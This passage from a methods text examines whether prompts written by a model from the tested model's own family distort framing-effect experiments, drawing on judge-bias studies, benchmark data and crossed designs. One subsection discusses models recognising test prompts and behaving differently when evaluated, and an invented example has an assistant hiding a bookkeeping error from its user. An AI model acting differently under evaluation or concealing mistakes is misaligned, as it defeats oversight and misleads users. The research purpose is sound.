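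| Target model | Effect in the researchers' wording | Effect in the paraphrases by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 74 |

All six models showed a large framing effect in both columns, and the averages are close, at 56 and 59 points. For individual models, the effect was up to 18 points larger or smaller with the model-written versions than with the human-written ones, with no consistent direction.

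Claude paraphrased only the original scenarios, not the mirrored ones, so the two columns cover slightly different material. In the originals, the outbreak and a reserve fund always appear as gains, and a storm and a wildfire always appear as losses. The mirrored scenarios balance the topics in the left-hand column, but the right-hand column mixes the effect of framing with any difference between topics. The paraphrases also share the structure of the researchers' text, and two per scenario are too few to show how much Claude's wording usually varies. The 18-point differences for Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick could come from the topics, from these particular sentences or from the change of writer.

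## How a generator from the tested model's family can distort the result

In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the paraphrases, and none of the six target models was a Claude model. The experiment therefore can't show whether a target model responds differently to prompts written by a model from its own family. A difference in results that appears only when the generator and the target share a family is a same-family effect. This effect is easy to confuse with a difference that appears with any generator, because models from different developers also write alike.

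A generator from the tested model's family could distort the result through several mechanisms. For most of them, the evidence comes from models that judged or wrote text, not from models that responded to prompts.

### When a distortion cancels out

Suppose two generators each write a pair for the invoice experiment, and the target model corrects the invoice at once at these invented rates:

| Who wrote the pair | Loss version | Gain version | Framing effect |
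|---|---|---|---|
| A generator from another family | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| A generator from the target's family | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

The related generator's wording raises the rates under both framings by 10 points, perhaps because it sounds more urgent. The framing effect stays the same when measured as the difference between the two rates, but the odds ratio falls slightly, from 1.91 to 1.83.

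A distortion that depends on the frame does not cancel. If the related generator's wording shifts the rate by *b*<sub>L</sub> under the loss version and by *b*<sub>G</sub> under the gain version, then

observed effect = *m* + *b*<sub>L</sub> − *b*<sub>G</sub>,

where *m* is again the effect of the manipulation. Suppose the wording changes only the loss rate. Raising it from 45% to 55% inflates the effect from 15 to 25 points, while lowering it to 35% shrinks the effect to 5. Lowering it to 25% reverses the effect to −5 points, and the model then seems to correct the invoice more often when it reads about a gain.

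This distortion is part of *w<sub>j</sub>*, and more pairs will not average it out if it comes from a habit of the generator.

### Familiar wording

A target model might act more readily on wording that it finds probable. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. For *n* words to which the model assigns the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*, it is

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>.

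Suppose a model gives the three words "will cost you" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.625. Their product is 0.125 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had faced two equally likely words at every step. If it gives "will sting you" the probabilities 0.5, 0.002 and 0.125, the perplexity is 20. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a powerful model could approach on text it has memorised, according to *Language Models* (2023).

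A generator tends to write wording to which it assigns high probability, and a target model with similar training will often assign that wording high probability too. If high-probability wording has more influence and both versions of the pair use it, the loss version will raise the correction rate further, the gain version will lower it further, and the framing effect will grow. If only one version uses it, the effect could change in either direction.

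The evidence on this mechanism concerns prompts, but it measures accuracy rather than behaviour. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested four models on nine tasks, with roughly 100 to 180 prompts per task. When OPT-175B sorted news articles by topic, its accuracy ranged from 41% to 71% across four similar questions. Accuracy was higher for prompts with lower perplexity, meaning those more familiar to the model (a correlation of −0.77). Most other tasks showed a weaker relationship in the same direction. For film reviews, the relationship was reversed in OPT-175B, which gave the correct answer a higher probability when the prompt's perplexity was higher (a correlation of +0.35).

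Gonen and colleagues had GPT-3 write paraphrases but tested only OPT and Bloom models, to keep the generator separate from the models under test. This precaution was sensible, but it means the study can't show whether prompts written by a related model have an advantage.

Later work gives less support for perplexity as a measure. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) describes a test that replaced the content of logic problems with nonsense words. Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity did not reliably predict how well models did. Familiarity may still matter in some other form, since *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions still do worse with valid phrasings missing from that training.

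If the target model's weights are public, the researcher can calculate the perplexity of every prompt. The most useful figure is the difference in perplexity between the loss and gain versions of each pair, because an imbalance could distort the framing effect.

### Choosing between human and model descriptions

A target model might also give more weight to text that resembles its own. If this made it rely more on what the prompt states, both framings would have more influence and the framing effect would grow. If it only made the model more likely to act, the rate of action would rise equally under both framings and the difference between them would stay the same.

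*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five models for a preference of this kind. A model read two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and recommended one. On average, the models chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for abstracts of scientific papers (78% against 61%) and for film summaries (70% against 58%). Only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of text, so the human figures are rough.

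In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) tested whether five models favoured descriptions they had written themselves. A model could choose its own text often because every model likes that text, or because it tends to choose model-written text in general, so Żatuchin adjusted for both tendencies. For products, models chose their own descriptions in 78.8% of trials and each other's in 77.5%. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The model that chose a set of descriptions most often was the one that had written it in 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer, chose each other's text slightly less often than the general pattern predicts.

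The analysis would almost certainly have detected a 5-point advantage, but it could easily have missed a 3-point one. It covers only models released by 2024. Żatuchin has a competing interest because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation from public data.

He applied the same method to a 2024 experiment with a different result. Four models answered questions after reading two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. They favoured their own passages about 20 points more than passages from the other family, and passages by a related model about 16 points more. But a passage that a model writes from memory tends to contain the answer it would have given anyway, so models from the same family may favour it because they would give the same answer. For a framing experiment, this suggests that a related generator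 is riskier when it invents the facts of a scenario than when the brief supplies them.

The general preference for model-written text also has exceptions. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models compared literary passages by people and by AI. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.7% of the time. This fell to 39.6% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and rose to 62.7% when the labels were swapped. Prompts in a framing experiment should therefore never mention who wrote them.

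### Judges and their relatives

When a model gives its own answers high scores, the answers may simply be good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by having both people and models score 5,364 answers. Nine models wrote the answers and also acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

judge's score = baseline + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for relatives' answers.

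GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The self-bias was around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A bias that small could still swap the ranks of two models with nearly equal scores.

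Other studies of judges also give mixed results. In one that Żatuchin reviews, 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the other. Studies that excluded the judges' own answers found advantages of 3 to 12 points for other models from the same family as the judge.

An average near zero can hide larger biases on particular traits. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the responses of ten models with those of GPT-4o on 40 traits, such as politeness. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shows more of the trait than GPT-4o. The two judges might differ for reasons unrelated to family, so the researchers used three other GPT models as a baseline.

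On politeness, for example, the Gemini judge scored these GPT models 0.30 higher on average than the Claude judge did, but scored Claude models only 0.12 higher. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.30 removes the Gemini judge's general tendency to give higher scores. Relative to the GPT models, Claude models therefore scored 0.18 higher with the Claude judge than with the Gemini judge.

Averaged over all traits, each judge raised its own family's scores by only about 0.02. On a single trait, the typical shift was 0.11 for Gemini models and 0.07 for Claude models, sometimes in their favour and sometimes against them. The largest shift was 0.54, for giving conclusions without full reasoning. Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether a judge favours models from its own family or interprets a trait in a way that suits their style. Some disagreements have little to do with family. On casual language, the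 two judges' scores for GPT-5.1 Chat differed by 0.60, although neither judge is a GPT model.

All of this concerns judging, but the target model in a framing experiment does not grade the prompt. The trait results matter more for screening, which has to check, among other things, that both versions express equal certainty. The shift for Gemini models on confident statements was 0.39, so a related judge could do this check poorly.

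### Softened prompts and added hints

Developers train models to avoid certain behaviour, and a generator with that training may weaken a prompt meant to elicit that behaviour. Suppose an experiment tests whether an assistant hides a bookkeeping mistake from its user. In the loss version, admitting the mistake will lose the user a client, and in the gain version, hiding it will keep the client. The assistant hides the mistake in 30% of runs under the loss version and 10% under the gain version, a framing effect of 20 points (these figures are invented).

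If the generator adds "the user values openness" to the loss version, where the temptation seems greater, and this lowers that version's rate to 15%, the effect shrinks to 5 points. Adding the hint to both versions would not solve the problem. The rates might fall to 12% and 3%, leaving an effect of 9 points, because a low rate has little room to fall.

The previous section described hints of this kind in model-written test questions, and there is also evidence from essay writing. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays on whether money leads to happiness were 69% more likely to stay neutral when participants relied heavily on a model than when they had no access to one. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have used it more. Still, a generator that tends toward neutrality could turn a clear loss into a balanced account of risks and benefits.

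In their editing experiment, three models revised student essays, which increased the use of positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. A generator might therefore exaggerate the loss instead of softening it, which would inflate the effect.

All three models changed the essays in a similar direction, so much of this tendency is not specific to one family. The degree of change differed, though. GPT-5 mini replaced the most vocabulary, and Claude Haiku changed the essays least.

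A same-family effect would also require the target model to react more strongly than other models do to hints from a model in its own family. This is plausible, since one developer may train both models on the same guidelines, and a hint phrased in the language of those guidelines could have more influence. But Abdulhai and colleagues measured what models write and did not test how other models respond to it. A researcher can test for the stronger reaction by adding the same hint to human-written pairs and comparing target models from several families.

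### When one family writes, checks and scores

Models from the same family are more likely to miss the same faulty pairs. If two checkers each miss 20% of faulty pairs and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the faulty pairs get past both. If they miss the same pairs, 20% get past both and the second check adds nothing.

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek models to produce 3,920 programming problems without human annotators, then tested more than 30 models on them, including DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the solutions, the test inputs and the problem descriptions. A smaller DeepSeek model then attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers discarded any that it solved every time, which removed about a quarter of the Python problems. R1 checked whether the tests matched the descriptions.

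Running the code provided an independent check, because the output can be compared with the expected output, but it could not show whether the description was clear. If a description omits a detail and every DeepSeek model fills the gap the same way, the problem will pass the check and be easier for DeepSeek models than for others. But the difficulty filter may have the opposite effect, since it removes problems that a DeepSeek model solves easily. The net effect could help or hurt DeepSeek models relative to others, so researchers have to measure it.

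A framing experiment has no program to run as an independent check, so a related model can miss a faulty pair of prompts. Scoring can add another error. Suppose a third model from the family counts "I have marked the charge for correction" as an immediate correction. This will increase the measured effect if the target writes that sentence more often under the loss version, and shrink or reverse it if the target writes it more often under the gain version.

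Using a model from another family to check the pairs and score the responses makes shared mistakes less likely, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Besides checking the pairs, people should therefore score a sample of the responses without knowing which version or source each response belongs to.

### Prompts that look like a test

Generated prompts may also look more like test questions than messages from real users. If the target model responds by behaving as its developer would want, it will show disapproved behaviour less often in both versions, and the framing effect will usually shrink. But if the prompts suggest a framing experiment in particular, the effect may grow, as it did when gpt-oss-120B received prompts that named the experiment.

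There is evidence that models process test prompts differently from prompts typical of real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of six models in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not prove that the models behave differently in tests, because a model can encode a difference without acting on it. Still, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

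Wording and layout are among the possible cues that a prompt is a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested how they affect GPT-OSS-20B. One set of prompts had a careful tone, headings like those in a marking scheme, and requests to "show your work", while the other used short requests for only an answer, as in ordinary use. A generator that tends to write tidy headings and complete explanations would produce prompts closer to the first set. However, neither study compared human-written prompts with model-written ones, so the link between generated wording and test recognition is still an inference.

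It is also unclear whether the generator's family matters here. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' own earlier replies and found that the models denied writing it mainly because its style did not match. The style of a generator from the same family might therefore seem less foreign to the tested model, or it might be easier to identify as machine-written, which would have the opposite effect.

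Researchers can check the responses for signs that the target recognized a test. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts comments that the scenario seems artificial, and even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". A judge can apply the rubric to every response, and researchers can then compare the ratings between the two prompt sets and between the loss and gain versions. A cue may influence the target without being mentioned in its response, so low ratings don't rule out an effect.

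### Why another developer's generator is only a partial remedy

The obvious precaution is to use a generator from another developer. Suppose that the distortion *b*<sub>L</sub> − *b*<sub>G</sub> has two parts, *c*, which is common to all generators, and *f*, which appears only when the generator and target are related. The observed effects are then

- related generator: *m* + *c* + *f*
- generator from another family: *m* + *c*

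Switching to a generator from another family removes the distortion specific to the tested model's family, but not the distortion common to model-generated prompts. Suppose the true framing effect is 15 points, the common distortion is −8 and the family distortion is −3. A generator from the tested model's family would then give an effect of 4 points, and one from another family would give 7. Several generators from other developers could all give 7 points and still be wrong. Human-written prompts don't have the common distortion, though their writers may have habits of their own.

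The common part could be large, because models resemble one another closely. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, asked 102 people and seven models from seven developers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a fork. They used embeddings to measure the distance between answers, where 0 means identical and higher values mean less alike. The average distance was 0.738 between two people and 0.459 between two models. Similar phrasing explains part of this gap, but a gap remained when the researchers compared only one-word answers (0.850 between people and 0.708 between models). Instructions to be as original as possible raised the distance between models to 0.576, still well below the distance between people.

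They also compared five Llama models with each other. The average distance was 0.441, against 0.445 for models from different developers, so using models from different developers added almost no variety on this measure. With so few models, the test could not have detected a small difference. The task also measures the variety of ideas, but two generators that follow the same brief might still phrase a loss differently.

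The preference for model-written text also extends beyond a model's own family. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of trials, although only one of the other four models was related to GPT-4. If this preference affects how models respond to prompts, it will do so whichever developer's model wrote them.

Some features differ between model families. Findeis and colleagues found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models had become about equally likely to compliment the user, but still differed in how much bold and italic text they used. Requiring all prompts to be in plain text removes this formatting difference, but not subtler ones.

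The boundaries between families are not clear either. A developer can train a model on the outputs of another company's model, and the new model may then pick up the other's phrasing and dispositions. Żatuchin's review includes work on "preference leakage" that counts models as related if one was trained on the other's outputs, as well as if they belong to the same family. That work found that judges favoured models related to them. A generator and a target model can therefore be related even if they have different names and developers. Developers rarely publish all their training data, so a researcher often can't rule this out. It is more accurate to describe such a generator as coming from another developer than to call it independent.

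## Testing for a same-family effect with several generators

Developers' names are a poor guide to whether two models are related, so a researcher who suspects a same-family effect has to measure it. This requires more than one generator and more than one target model. If one target reacts strongly to prompts from a related generator, the reason may instead be that the generator writes prompts that would sway any model, or that the target is easily swayed by any prompt.

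### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every target model answers every generator's prompts, as well as the human-written set. All the generators work from the same brief and list of situations. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each supply one generator and one target. The table gives invented framing effects in percentage points, with pairs from the same developer in bold.

| | Human-written | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
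|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 10 | **16** | 18 | 12 |
| Target B | 10 | 12 | **22** | 12 |
| Target C | 18 | 20 | 26 | **24** |

Simple comparisons are misleading because generator B writes stronger prompts for every target and target C is more suggestible than the others. Target B's framing effect is 10 points larger with its own family's generator than with the other two, and target A's is only 1 point larger, even though the same-family effect is the same size for both.

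Two subtractions recover it. The first takes the human-written result away from the rest of its row, which removes the target's general suggestibility:

| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | **6** | 8 | 2 |
| Target B | 2 | **12** | 2 |
| Target C | 2 | 8 | **6** |

The second comparison is between the related target and the other two in each column, which removes the effect of the generator's general strength. The difference is 6 − 2 = 4 points for A, 12 − 8 = 4 for B and 6 − 2 = 4 for C. The off-diagonal numbers (2, 8 and 2) measure how far each generator's prompts differ from the human-written ones for reasons unrelated to family.

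Real results are noisier, so a researcher would fit all the generated cells at once:

framing effect = μ + *T* + *G* + *f* × *S*,

where μ is the overall level, *T* is the target's suggestibility, *G* is the generator's strength, and *S* is 1 if the two are related and 0 otherwise. The same-family coefficient *f* is 4 in the example. The full analysis also needs random effects for the variant pairs, as before.

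The formula assumes that suggestibility adds the same number of points whichever generator wrote the prompts. If target C instead doubles every effect, two generators that produce effects of 10 and 16 points in an ordinary target would produce 20 and 32 in C. The gap grows from 6 to 12 points, and if the stronger generator belongs to C's family, the subtraction gives a false same-family effect of 6 points. Testing an unrelated target that is just as suggestible would reveal the mistake, because it would show the same 12-point gap.

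### Tests that measure choices

Most tests with generated prompts measure accuracy, but a few measure choices or treatment of users and so come closer to a framing experiment. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) generated questions in versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one question, a co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the user when he was male and an equal split when she was female. These questions resemble variant pairs, but they change who is asking rather than how the situation is described.

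GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and judged the answers. GPT-5 showed the least bias of the tested models, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, so two of the three least biased models came from the generator's developer. These models may be less biased, but GPT-5-mini may also write questions that models from its own family handle well, or judge their answers leniently. The ranking cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a researcher could do so by changing the generator while keeping the judge, and then changing the judge while keeping the questions. A study with 47 participants found that the judge's scores correlate well with human judgement, which makes leniency less of a concern, but it did not test whether the judge is more lenient towards models from its own family.

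The way the questions were selected can also distort comparisons between target models. The system rewrites questions over several rounds to draw more bias out of a particular target, and the final collection keeps only high-scoring ones. A target used in this process faces questions chosen because it did badly on them, so it can look more biased than a target that was not used, whichever family wrote the questions.

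*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on which of two social roles a person should put first, such as parent or researcher. GPT-4.1 wrote the situations at three levels of urgency, and the score measures how far a model's choices depart from always putting the more urgent role first. A lower score means urgency matters more, and random choices would score 50. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 on its own situations, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.1, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 76.5.

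The GPT models have no visible advantage in these figures. However, the figures come from one generator and fill only one column of the crossed table, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 would have scored 65 or 80 on situations from another generator. To find out, researchers can have another model write situations for the same roles and urgency levels, then retest all the targets. If only the GPT models' scores change relative to the rest, a same-family effect is a plausible explanation.

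Sometimes several of the tested models are also used to build the test. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to infer the motives of characters in picture stories, and Grok and Gemini models were both used to build the test and evaluated on it. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest score when partly correct answers counted (55.0%), but Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, which belongs to neither family, gave the most fully correct answers (39.2%). Chung and colleagues ran a robustness analysis but still caution that a shared style could have affected the Grok and Gemini results.

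### Comparisons that remove only one influence

With several generators, the simplest summary compares a model's results on its own family's prompts with its results on other families' prompts. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *BenchBench* for eight model families on computer science questions. Six families were more accurate on questions by their own family, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Qwen and Claude models were less accurate on theirs, by 3.1 and 9.1 points respectively.

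This comparison holds the target constant, so the target's overall strength cannot distort it, but differences in how hard the generators' questions are can. Qwen's and Claude's questions were the hardest for the panel as a whole, with average accuracies of 84.6% and 85.7%, compared with 88.0% to 90.7% for the other six generators. Zheng and colleagues warn that such differences in difficulty can look like family bias.

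A rough correction for the general difficulty of each generator's questions changes the sign of Qwen's result. Qwen's questions were about 4.2 points harder than the average of the other generators' questions, so the Qwen models' disadvantage of 3.1 points becomes an advantage of about 1 point. Claude's questions were about 3.0 points harder, which still leaves the Claude models with a disadvantage of about 6 points. The correction is approximate because the difficulty figures cover only automatically marked questions and include the related models' answers. Claude's result is also based on only 243 answers.

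Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, made the opposite comparison. Four generators wrote problems in which a model has to find a flaw in a short text, such as a sentence that does not belong, and 12 models tried to solve them. The "bias index" for each generator is the average accuracy of related models minus that of unrelated ones. Because both groups attempt the same problems, hard problems cannot distort the index, but differences in the models' ability can.

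Yoa and colleagues report values of −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, +2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama, which they take as confirmation that there is no family advantage. Applying the stated formula to the paper's own accuracy figures for all 12 models instead gives about +13.9 for GPT, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for Llama.

These larger values are not evidence of family bias either. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly on the problems regardless of who wrote them, with overall accuracies of 19.5% and 25.3%. Their low scores pull down their own families' averages and make GPT models look better by comparison. The index would show this pattern even if authorship had no effect on any model's accuracy.

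### A real crossed table

The paper contains enough data to remove both influences. For the four models that served as both generators and targets, the table below gives percent accuracy on the first drafts of the problems, with each model's score on its own problems in bold.

| Target model | Problems by GPT-4o | Problems by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Problems by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Problems by Llama 3.3 70B |
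|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **94.3** | 83.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.3 | **82.4** | 85.4 | 88.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.7 | 83.9 | **88.9** | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 82.7 | 89.3 | **92.4** |

Every row and column has exactly one bold cell, so differences between targets and between generators cancel in the averages. The bold cells average 89.5% and the others 87.9%, an advantage of 1.6 points.

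A permutation test can check whether this could be chance. Four targets can be matched one to one with four generators in 24 ways. If the true match has no influence, it should be as likely as any other to give the highest average. Here it does give the highest average of the 24, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

The advantage disappears in the finished problems, where the bold cells average 57.9% and the others 58.3%. The true match ranks 15th of the 24. The process for making the problems harder may explain this. A generator kept revising a problem until the same model, acting as a "student", failed to solve it or the attempts ran out. The finished set therefore contains many problems that their own generator got wrong, which would hide an advantage.

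Another experiment fits this explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the problems, GPT-4o checked them and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the student. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower on these problems than its average on the four original sets, the largest drop among the seven models compared.

The 1.6-point advantage is not good evidence of an effect of familiar wording, because each generator also checked its own drafts, so problems on which it agreed with its own answer key were more likely to pass. The advantage is also less certain across all 12 targets, most of which are only relatives of a generator. There, the adjusted same-family effect is about 1.0 point in the drafts and 1.5 points in the finished problems, and both could be due to chance.

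Choosing prompts by the target's responses can also create or hide a same-family effect, which is another reason not to choose them that way.

### Estimating one coefficient for all families

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) directly estimated a same-family coefficient. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 600 programming tasks each, and nine models tried to solve all 1,800. Six of the nine belong to the same family as one of the generators, and the others are Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

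The researchers used a regression to predict whether a model would solve a task, with terms for the tested model, the generator's family, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the expected code. The terms for the model and the generator serve the same purpose as the two subtractions in the invented table. Without the other terms, if one generator wrote more short Python tasks and other models in its family were good at those, the result would look like a family effect.

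The same-family coefficient was small and not statistically significant. The nine models also ranked similarly whichever generator's tasks the researchers used, with a correlation of at least 0.91. This study has the most careful design of the benchmark studies, and its results count against a large, general same-family advantage in programming.

This result does not rule out smaller or more specific effects. A non-significant coefficient does not show that the effect is zero, for the reasons given earlier for equivalence tests. Two rankings of nine models can correlate at 0.91 even if one model moves up two places. The generators were also older than the tested models from the same developers, so the results provide little evidence about a generator and a target from the same generation. Human reviewers removed tasks that looked too much like a textbook, which may have removed some of the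 features that related models share.

### Why an average near zero does not clear a pair

A single same-family coefficient averages over all related pairs of generator and target, so opposite biases can cancel. If one generator's prompts inflate the framing effect in a related target by 20 points, and another generator's prompts shrink it by 20 points in a different related target, the coefficient is zero even though both experiments misestimate the effect.

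Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, reported the separate gaps behind such an average. Models from several families wrote tasks that require tools such as databases and web services, and a model solved a task only if all three of its attempts succeeded. For 17 models, the researchers compared success on tasks by the model's own family with success on the rest. The average gap was +0.5 points, but individual gaps ranged from −19.0 to +28.2. The four largest were:

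| Target model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Gap (points) | Approximate number of own-family tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 | 45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 | 115 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 | 30 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 | 25 |

The last column, calculated from each model's overall score, shows that the two negative gaps are based on few tasks. With about 25 tasks, MiniMax-M3's success rate could easily be off by 15 points, and one or two gaps of this size among 17 models are not very surprising. The gaps for GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1 are too large for chance to explain well.

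These gaps could still come from the difficulty of the tasks. Like the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, each gap compares the same target on tasks from different generators. If GLM models wrote easy tasks, GLM-5.1 would do better on them, but so would every other model. Checking how unrelated models did on the same tasks would show whether difficulty explains the gaps.

For a researcher planning an experiment with one generator and one target, the spread of the 17 gaps matters more than their average, because the result depends on the gap for that pair. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a single pair's gap could plausibly lie 20 points from the average. The 95% interval for the average runs from about −6 to 7 if the gaps are treated as independent. Some of the spread is due to chance and some to task difficulty, so the true family effects vary less than the gaps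 do, but the data do not show how much less.

Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated their ranking after leaving out the tasks that each model's own family had generated. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, but the order of the 24 models hardly changed. A framing experiment with several generators can likewise leave out the prompts generated by each target's own family. Targets from different families then answer different prompts, so differences between targets may partly reflect which prompts were left out for each.

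Kamiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues which found that models get inflated scores on benchmarks they generated themselves. The effect may not extend to other models in the same family, because there the generator and target are less closely related. It is still a good reason never to let the target model write its own prompts.

### From accuracy to framing effects

Accuracy is a single rate and a framing effect is the difference between two rates, so a same-family effect can appear in one measure but not the other.

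Suppose a related generator's wording makes the invoice assistant correct the error 5 points more often under the loss version and 5 points less often under the gain version. The framing effect grows by 10 points, but the correction rate averaged over both versions does not change. A test based only on this average, as accuracy tests are, would miss this same-family effect. It would also detect a shift that is equal under both versions, even though such a shift does not change the framing effect.

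Wording also has less room to affect results on tasks with a correct answer, so the benchmark studies are weak evidence for or against a same-family effect on framing. They make a large general advantage for related models less likely, but neither the small coefficient reported by Kumarappan and colleagues nor the 28-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini predicts what will happen to a framing effect. To find out, a researcher has to run the crossed design and measure the framing effect in each cell.

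### Swapping the generator

A researcher who lacks the resources for a full crossed design can run a smaller check. They keep the brief, situations, target model and scoring the same, replace the related generator with one from another developer, and repeat the experiment. If the framing effect hardly changes, the result does not depend much on which of the two generators wrote the prompts.

A change is harder to interpret, because a single swap can show that the generator matters but not that family does. In the invented table at the start of this section, target A has a framing effect of 16 points with generator A. Switching to generator B gives 18, which suggests that the related generator weakened the effect by 2 points. Switching to generator C gives 12, which suggests that it strengthened the effect by 4. The second estimate is correct only because generators A and C happen to be equally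 strong.

Adding a target that is unrelated to both generators solves this problem. Target C has an effect of 20 points with generator A and 26 with generator B, a difference of −6. Neither generator is its relative, so this difference reflects only their general strength. For target A, the difference is 16 − 18 = −2. Subtracting one from the other gives the same-family effect:

(16 − 18) − (20 − 26) = −2 + 6 = 4 points.

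### The minimum design for a small budget

The smallest design that can test one suspicious pair therefore has five parts:

- the target model of interest
- a generator from its family
- a generator from another developer
- a second target from a third developer
- a human-written set

Both targets answer all three sets of prompts. The subtraction uses only the two model-generated sets, but the researcher needs the human-written set to detect a distortion that both generators share.

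Suppose each source writes 20 variant pairs and each target answers each version 200 times, for a total of 3 × 20 × 2 × 2 × 200 = 48,000 responses. The precision of the estimate depends on how differently the two targets react to the same pair. If the difference between their framing effects varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 6 points, on top of chance variation between runs, the 95% interval for the same-family effect extends about 6 points either way. This is precise enough to detect an effect of 10 points but not one of 3.

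If this costs too much, it is better to cut runs than pairs. With 100 runs per version, the interval extends about 7 points either way. With 10 pairs per source and 200 runs per version, it extends between 8 and 9. Both options need 24,000 responses.

A researcher who can test only one target should use prompts from the other developer's generator for the main experiment, then swap in prompts from the generator related to the target. If the two sets of prompts give different framing effects, the researcher can report that the result depends on the generator but should not attribute the difference to a same-family effect.

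## What agreement and disagreement between the sets show

If a framing effect persists when a different model generates the prompts and also appears in the human-written set, that agreement is evidence that the manipulation causes the effect. How strong the evidence is depends on whether the human-written set could have revealed another cause.

### What a second set can rule out

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods of detecting it agree. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes a four-step search for robust results, in which researchers apply several independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it doesn't. If three methods each have a 0.1 probability of misleading researchers and their errors are independent, the probability that all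 three mislead them is only 0.1³ = 0.001.

Two sets of prompts for one target model are far from independent. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that tests don't have to be independent to be useful. One of his main examples is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 noticed pollen grains of one plant moving about in water. The unusual size and shape of those grains could have caused the motion, so Brown tried pollen from other plants. He then tried powdered minerals, in case the cause was a force peculiar to living matter. The particles moved every time. His experiments had almost everything in common, and a mistake in one could easily have affected the rest. Each was still useful because the particles would have stayed still if a particular rival explanation had been true.

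The same test applies to prompts. Suppose the bookkeepers wrote "will cost" in their loss versions and "could save" in their gain versions, and a critic attributes the effect to that difference in certainty. A generated set with equal certainty in both versions can show whether the critic is right, because the critic's explanation predicts no effect there. But if the critic attributes the effect to the sentence that the researcher added to every message, the generated set can't test that explanation, because it contains the same sentence.

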